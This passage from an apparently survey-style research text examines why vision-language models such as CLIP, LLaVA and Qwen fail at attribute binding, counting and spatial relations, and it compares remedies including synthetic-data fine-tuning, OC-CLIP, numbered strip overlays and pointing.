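Spatial scores were similarly low in SigLIP (0.038) and at the last token of the prompt in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.115), but the tokens of the edited word in LLaVA still scored at least 0.86. SigLIP compares only its final text vector with the image, so information missing from that vector can't affect the match. LLaVA can still attend to the word "beneath" when it writes an answer, so a low score at the last token doesn't show that the relation is unavailable.

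### Why the proposed locations differ

The experiments place the failure at different points, but they also follow different information through different models:

| Stimuli | Last point where a probe succeeds | Proposed location of the failure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour grids | patch tokens before merging | anywhere after the vision encoder | merging, language model or writing |
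| Rendered blocks | connector output | use of the visual input by the language model | which layers, and whether the model has learned the task |
| Edited captions | tokens of the relation word | pooling of the sentence | how much a probe with more data would recover |

The clearest difference comes from the models' architecture. CLIP pools each caption into one vector, while Qwen3.5 passes many image tokens to its language model, and this step seems to preserve the counts. A finding about CLIP's text vector is therefore weak evidence about why Qwen miscounts cubes, even though both models make mistakes about how a scene is arranged.

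Where the information is lost depends on the task, even within one kind of architecture. A grid cell's colour is visible in a single patch, but the model has to reproduce hundreds of cells in order. Counting blocks takes only a few numbers, but the model has to combine two views. Shorter questions made almost no difference for the blocks, while errors on grids follow the order in which the model writes the cells. A single explanation for both results, such as poor access to visual information, would not explain why they differ.

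The apparent location of the loss also depends on the probe. With only linear probes on averaged features, the researchers would have concluded that the vision encoder lacks the exact colour counts. With a probe that selects tokens, the loss appears after the connector instead. For captions, the loss appears to be in the text encoder's early layers, where the pooled score is already low, but giving the probe the position of the edited word moves the apparent loss to the pooling step.

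These differences also apply to Kang and colleagues' diagnoses, which place many of LLaVA's spatial errors in the vision encoder and many of Llama's in the transfer of information to the words. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with a CLIP encoder, and judging left and right in photographs is a different task from reading a grid or counting blocks. These diagnoses and the newer studies could therefore both be right, even though they disagree.

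To compare the stages directly, researchers would have to follow one set of scenes through one model. They could render objects with the same colour counts in flat and 3D arrangements, then train the same kind of probe on the same number of examples at the encoder, the connector and each layer of the language model. They could then patch the layers where the probe's accuracy drops. Repeating this on a contrastive model with the same encoder would show how much of the difference comes from pooling.

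## Remedies, and whether they carry over to photographs

### The realism objection

*PUG* notes that researchers often play down results on synthetic images because the images lack realism. People rarely ask a VLM about cubes on a grey floor. A dataset like CLEVR has a few shapes and colours in a single setting, so scores on it may be a poor guide to how a model handles a photograph of a busy street.

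Defenders of rendered tests usually argue that failures on easy scenes still matter. If CLIP can't tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere, it has no general ability to bind attributes to objects, and the clutter in a photograph is unlikely to help.

This reply holds only if scenes easy for people are also easy for models, which isn't always true. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 43.0% of spatial-relation questions correctly on flat drawings, 64.0% on rendered 3D scenes and 69.4% on photographs. The questions differed too, so realism may not be the cause, but drawings may be unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on photographs. Researchers therefore need to check that the model can handle the images, as Clark and Jaini did with their control tasks. Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026), in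 *Getting to the Point*, did so by testing four pretrained models on their drawings before any fine-tuning. The models counted one to nine shapes correctly 67 to 87% of the time.

The reply also doesn't apply to successes or to findings about internal mechanisms. A model can succeed on a small set of scenes by learning each of its few objects separately, which wouldn't help with photographs. Position IDs were found in scenes laid out on a grid, where every shape fills exactly four patches. This shows that a model can use position IDs, but not that it does so in a photograph where a dog hides half of a cat.

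A claim that a remedy works needs evidence from photographs. Photographs alone aren't enough, because a model can improve on a benchmark like ARO by learning which captions sound normal. The most convincing remedies improve results on both photographs and rendered scenes.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on rendered scenes

The PUG researchers made a training set called PUG:AR4T (Attributes and Relations for Training), with 249,986 captioned images. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on it and compared the result with a CLIP model that another team had fine-tuned on SyViC, the set made with ThreeDWorld. These are the accuracies in percent:

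| Test | CLIP | After PUG:AR4T | After SyViC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 59.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| ARO, attributes | 62.2 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 48.0 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 60.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| ARO, average | 57.3 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| PUG:SPAR, left or right, one animal | 49.8 | 50.8 | – |
| PUG:SPAR, left or right, two animals | 54.4 | 54.2 | – |

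The ARO average rose by eight points, but CLIP still couldn't distinguish left from right on PUG:SPAR. The one-point rise for one animal is within sampling error. Training on a million images instead raised the ARO average to 67.5 and left the PUG:SPAR scores at 50.2 and 54.2.

On the relations that ARO shares with the PUG data, fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy from 55.5 to 75.2, even though ARO's photographs look less like the training images than PUG:SPAR's scenes do. It therefore seems unlikely that CLIP learned left and right only for the objects in its training set, a possibility raised by the different 3D models in PUG:SPAR and PUG:AR4T.

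A better explanation is that a quarter of a million well-formed captions taught CLIP to prefer normal sentences. That would help on ARO, where half of the average comes from tests of word order, but not on PUG:SPAR, where both captions sound equally normal. *PUG* also takes the result to confirm that ARO is unreliable. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning CLIP on the same captions with the images shuffled. If the ARO scores rose just as much, the images would have contributed nothing to the gain.

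*Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (Cascante-Bonilla, Shehada and colleagues, 2023) introduces SyViC, a set of 767,738 image-caption pairs, about 598,000 of them from 1,680 videos. A program places one to eight objects in a scene, chosen from 2,304 models, and gives them random colours and materials. It also adds up to four moving human figures and films the scene from several viewpoints. A simple grammar then turns the simulator's record of each frame into a caption.

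Frames from one video show the same objects in different arrangements, so a list of objects isn't enough to match each frame with its caption. Web captions rarely provide such contrasts, and training on SyViC may not provide many either. Each video contributes about 356 pairs, so a randomly chosen caption describes another frame of the same video only about once in 2,000 draws.

The researchers also tried to keep CLIP from forgetting what it had learned from photographs. They froze each weight matrix W and trained only a small correction, giving a new matrix W + AB, where A and B are narrow matrices with few entries. They made the rendered frames look more like photographs, split long captions, and tried averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. Accuracy rose by 9.9% on ARO and 4.3% on VL-Checklist, another benchmark of attributes and relations, while accuracy on ordinary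 classification fell by less than 1%.

PUG:AR4T achieved a similar ARO score without these steps, and the PUG researchers attribute this to its more realistic images. If the gain comes from the captions, though, ARO can't show whether realism helped. The researchers couldn't run the SyViC model on PUG:SPAR because it wasn't public at the time, so it's also unclear whether SyViC's ARO gains come from its captions.

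### Matching each phrase to its own part of the image

More data may not help much if the problem is that CLIP compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. Assouel, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, replaced this comparison with one that handles each object separately. Their model, OC-CLIP, works as follows:

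1. A language model splits the caption into objects and relations. "A red apple to the left of a blue car" becomes "red apple", "blue car" and the relation "to the left of".
2. CLIP's text encoder turns each of these into its own vector.
3. The objects from the caption compete for the image's patch tokens. For each patch, the model divides a total weight of 1 among the objects, so a patch that strongly matches "red apple" contributes little to "blue car". Some extra vectors absorb the parts of the image that the caption doesn't mention.
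4. The weighted patches for each object form a new vector, called a slot.
5. The model compares each slot with the text vector for its object and checks each relation against the two slots involved.

For M objects and P relations, the match score is

[α Σ cos(Nᵢ, Sᵢ) + β Σ f(r, S_subject, S_object)] / (αM + βP),

where Nᵢ is the text vector of object i, Sᵢ is its slot, and α and β are learned weights. The relation term is

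f = cos(r, g(r, S_subject) + h(r, S_object)),

where r is the relation's text vector, and g and h are two small networks. If g and h were identical, swapping the subject and the object wouldn't change the sum, and "apple left of car" would get the same score as "car left of apple".

The researchers tested colour and texture binding on a new set made with the PUG environment, not on PUG:SPAR itself. It has 20 animals, 4 textures and 5 backgrounds. Both OC-CLIP and an ordinary OpenCLIP model trained on some of the possible pairs of textured animals, with captions that swapped the textures for some of these pairs. They then had to choose between a true and a swapped caption. These are the results in percent for pairs seen in training:

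| Model and share of pairs in training | No swapped captions | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, 30% of pairs | 53 | 58 | 67 | 78 |
| OpenCLIP, 70% of pairs | 70 | 78 | 86 | 81 |
| OC-CLIP, 30% of pairs | 90 | 92 | 93 | 96 |
| OC-CLIP, 70% of pairs | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

OC-CLIP trained without swapped captions did better than OpenCLIP trained with them, even when OC-CLIP had seen fewer than half as many pairs. It also did well on photographs. On SugarCrepe's swapped attributes, it scored 16.5 points higher than an OpenCLIP model fine-tuned on data of the same kind. Accuracy rose from chance to over 89% on COCO-spatial and reached 92% on GQA-spatial, a similar set. Earlier researchers had found that CLIP-like models stayed close to chance on spatial relations even after fine-tuning on many examples.

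Part of the gain comes from using a separate language model to split the caption first, so CLIP's text encoder doesn't have to keep "red apple" and "blue car" apart in one vector. Part of the gain on relations may come from the training objective. The loss for relations compares each true description with one in which the subject and object are swapped, although the paper describes the method as needing no additional hard negatives. OC-CLIP is therefore trained on swapped relations but not on swapped attributes.

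OC-CLIP is also less convenient than CLIP for searching large image collections, because its slots depend on the caption and so it can't reduce each image to a single vector in advance. But when Assouel, Bordes and colleagues trained OC-CLIP and OpenCLIP from scratch on web captions, OC-CLIP's classification accuracy on ImageNet was 12.7 points higher.

*No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, 2026) uses a similar idea but adds no computation when the model is run. Its method matches short caption phrases with the relevant parts of the image during training, and achieves state-of-the-art results on standard compositionality benchmarks. Pham argues that the encoders otherwise lose the information needed to learn binding. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Koishigarina and colleagues, whose LABCLIP recovered the pairings on rendered scenes from CLIP's unchanged image vectors.

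### Drawing lines on the image

Generative VLMs already receive separate tokens for each part of the image, so remedies for these models focus on how they use those tokens. Izadi and colleagues draw three horizontal lines across the image, number the four resulting strips, and tell the model to scan them in order. Each strip contains fewer objects than the whole image, so fewer should compete for the model's attention. The method needs no training and only one query.

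They tested it on flat and 3D scenes from Campbell and colleagues' generator and on photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the lines, with the counts averaged over scenes of 10 to 20 objects for the generated images:

| Task and model | Flat | 3D | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, GPT-4o | 12.0 → 38.8 | 15.0 → 31.0 | 29.8 → 35.7 |
| Counting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 → 10.7 | 17.3 → 22.0 | 2.1 → 6.4 |
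| Counting, Llama 4 Scout | 6.3 → 19.1 | 14.0 → 36.4 | 29.2 → 31.7 |
| Counting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.8 → 40.8 | 8.5 → 26.7 | 18.9 → 17.3 |
| Relations, GPT-4o | 43.0 → 52.5 | 64.0 → 68.5 | 69.4 → 77.4 |
| Relations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.2 → 36.3 | 72.5 → 76.5 | 37.4 → 46.2 |
| Relations, Llama 4 Scout | 29.5 → 27.5 | 55.0 → 58.5 | 58.7 → 66.8 |
| Relations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.5 → 50.0 | 78.0 → 82.5 | 80.1 → 77.0 |

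The gains in counting were mostly much smaller on photographs than on generated scenes. For relations, three of the four models improved more on photographs than on 3D scenes. Qwen2.5-VL got slightly worse on photographs in both tasks.

Its large gain on flat counting is also doubtful. With the lines, the model was right 45%, 59% and 77% of the time for 12, 16 and 20 objects, but only 13% and 10% for 14 and 18. The image has four strips, and the model may often answer as if each contained the same number of objects, which always gives a multiple of four. Its 41% for ten objects doesn't fit this explanation. Testing odd numbers of objects, which were left out, would help to check it.

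The researchers also tested visual search, scoring it by the harmonic mean of accuracy on images with and without the target. A model that always answers "absent" scores zero, although it is right half the time. With the lines, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 on flat scenes and from 0.91 to 0.93 on 3D scenes. When the models had to describe every object, the lines reduced errors for Claude and Qwen but increased them for Llama. For GPT-4o, they helped only on flat scenes.

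Further tests with GPT-4o show which parts of the method matter. On flat scenes, numbered strips raised counting accuracy from 16.9% to 31.6%, but the same lines without numbers raised it only to 19.1%. Columns and grids didn't help with counting, though they helped with search about as much as the strips did. Asking the model to think step by step, without changing the image, was less effective than adding the lines. But the counting prompt also contained extra instructions, so the lines may not account for all of the improvement.

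### Pointing to each object

Pointing extends the idea of going through a scene in order by having the model write the coordinates of each object before it answers. For example, it might write that there is a gray T at x = 4.3, y = 16.4, then a gray F at x = 4.3, y = 30.1, and so on. The model reads the earlier coordinates when it writes each new pair, so it has a record of the objects it has already covered.

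Haputhanthri and colleagues studied attention in Molmo-7B, an open VLM trained to point at objects. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention moved to the corresponding object, most precisely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they used the pattern for an earlier object, the model pointed to that object again, then returned to where it had left off. A few attention heads in layer 19 produced most of this effect. The researchers found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, and switching off a few of them substantially reduced its accuracy, while switching off random heads didn't.

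To test whether pointing prevents binding errors, researchers fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point before answering and another to answer directly. The search images contained 50 flat letters, and both versions learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the images contained more copies of the target, which should make the task easier, only the version that pointed still did well. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity in the training images rather than how to search.

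The researchers got a similar result for counting. They trained both versions on images with up to 10 objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The version that pointed still counted well on flat shapes, while the direct version fell to 0%. The test gave pointing an advantage, because the direct version had never had to answer with a number above ten. On photographs, pointing also worked better for larger numbers, but both versions had trouble even with the numbers they had trained on.

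Alghisi and colleagues provide more detailed results for four models. They trained them on one to nine flat shapes and tested them on 10 to 18. They also trained them on photographs of one to ten household objects on a floor or table, and tested them on photographs of 11 to 20. They scored pointing in two ways, by the total that the model wrote at the end and by the number of points it had listed. These are the accuracies in percent on the larger numbers:

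| Model | Flat, direct | Flat, written total | Flat, number of points | Photos, direct | Photos, written total | Photos, number of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.9 | 19.4 | 80.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 46.2 | 95.0 | 8.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 30.2 | 72.2 | 92.2 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 18.8 | 25.9 | 31.0 |

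Pointing helped on both kinds of image, but even the best model got only a third of the photographs right. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that stacked and partly hidden objects made the photographs harder. On photographs with up to ten objects, the models that pointed got 76 to 82% right, and those that answered directly got 69 to 75%.

The Qwen models often located the right objects but then wrote the wrong total. Haputhanthri and colleagues' experiments used numbered coordinates, so the model could copy the last number as its answer. Alghisi and colleagues' models had to count the items in an unnumbered list, which may explain why their written totals were less reliable. Repeating Alghisi and colleagues' experiment with a numbered list would test this.

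The models that pointed seem to compute the total from the list of coordinates, not the picture. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates but replaced the image with a black one, accuracy changed by less than two points. When they kept the image but removed one pair of coordinates, accuracy fell by more than 80 points because the models didn't detect the missing object. The coordinates also have to be meaningful. Training the models to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates reduced accuracy on larger numbers by 60 to 91 points.

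If a model has had no special training, asking it to point can make it count less accurately. InternVL3.5's accuracy on 10 to 18 shapes fell from 46.8% to 24.4%, and the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 model, fell from 22.5% to 16.6%.

These counting results are only indirect evidence about attribute binding. After training, the models that pointed averaged at least 99.6% accuracy on every new combination of colour and shape. But all the objects in those images matched the question, so a model asked for the number of blue stars could count everything. In a harder test, the researchers included up to nine objects of other colours and shapes. When pointing, InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B remained almost perfect, but the other two models' accuracy fell faster than when they answered directly.

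### Which gains appear on both kinds of image

| Remedy | Flat or rendered images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on PUG:AR4T | no gain on left and right | gain on ARO |
| Fine-tuning on SyViC | not tested on PUG:SPAR | gain on ARO and VL-Checklist |
| OC-CLIP | gain on attributes | gain on attributes and relations |
| Numbered lines | gain on counting, search and most tests of relations | gain on counting and relations in three of four models |
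| Pointing | gain on counting and search, flat shapes only | gain on counting |

The strongest evidence for attribute binding comes from OC-CLIP, which improved on swapped attributes in both generated images and photographs. Generative VLMs improved at counting and spatial relations in both kinds of image, but the tests of search and scene description, which depend more directly on attribute binding, used only generated images.

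The researchers who studied pointing trained separate models on flat shapes and on photographs, so their results show that the method works on both kinds of image, but not that training on one carries over to the other. Kang and colleagues' results with a spatial-ID loss are better evidence of transfer, since training on collages of rendered objects improved answers about photographs. To test transfer for pointing, researchers could train a model on rendered scenes with occlusion and several kinds of object, then test it on photographs without further training.
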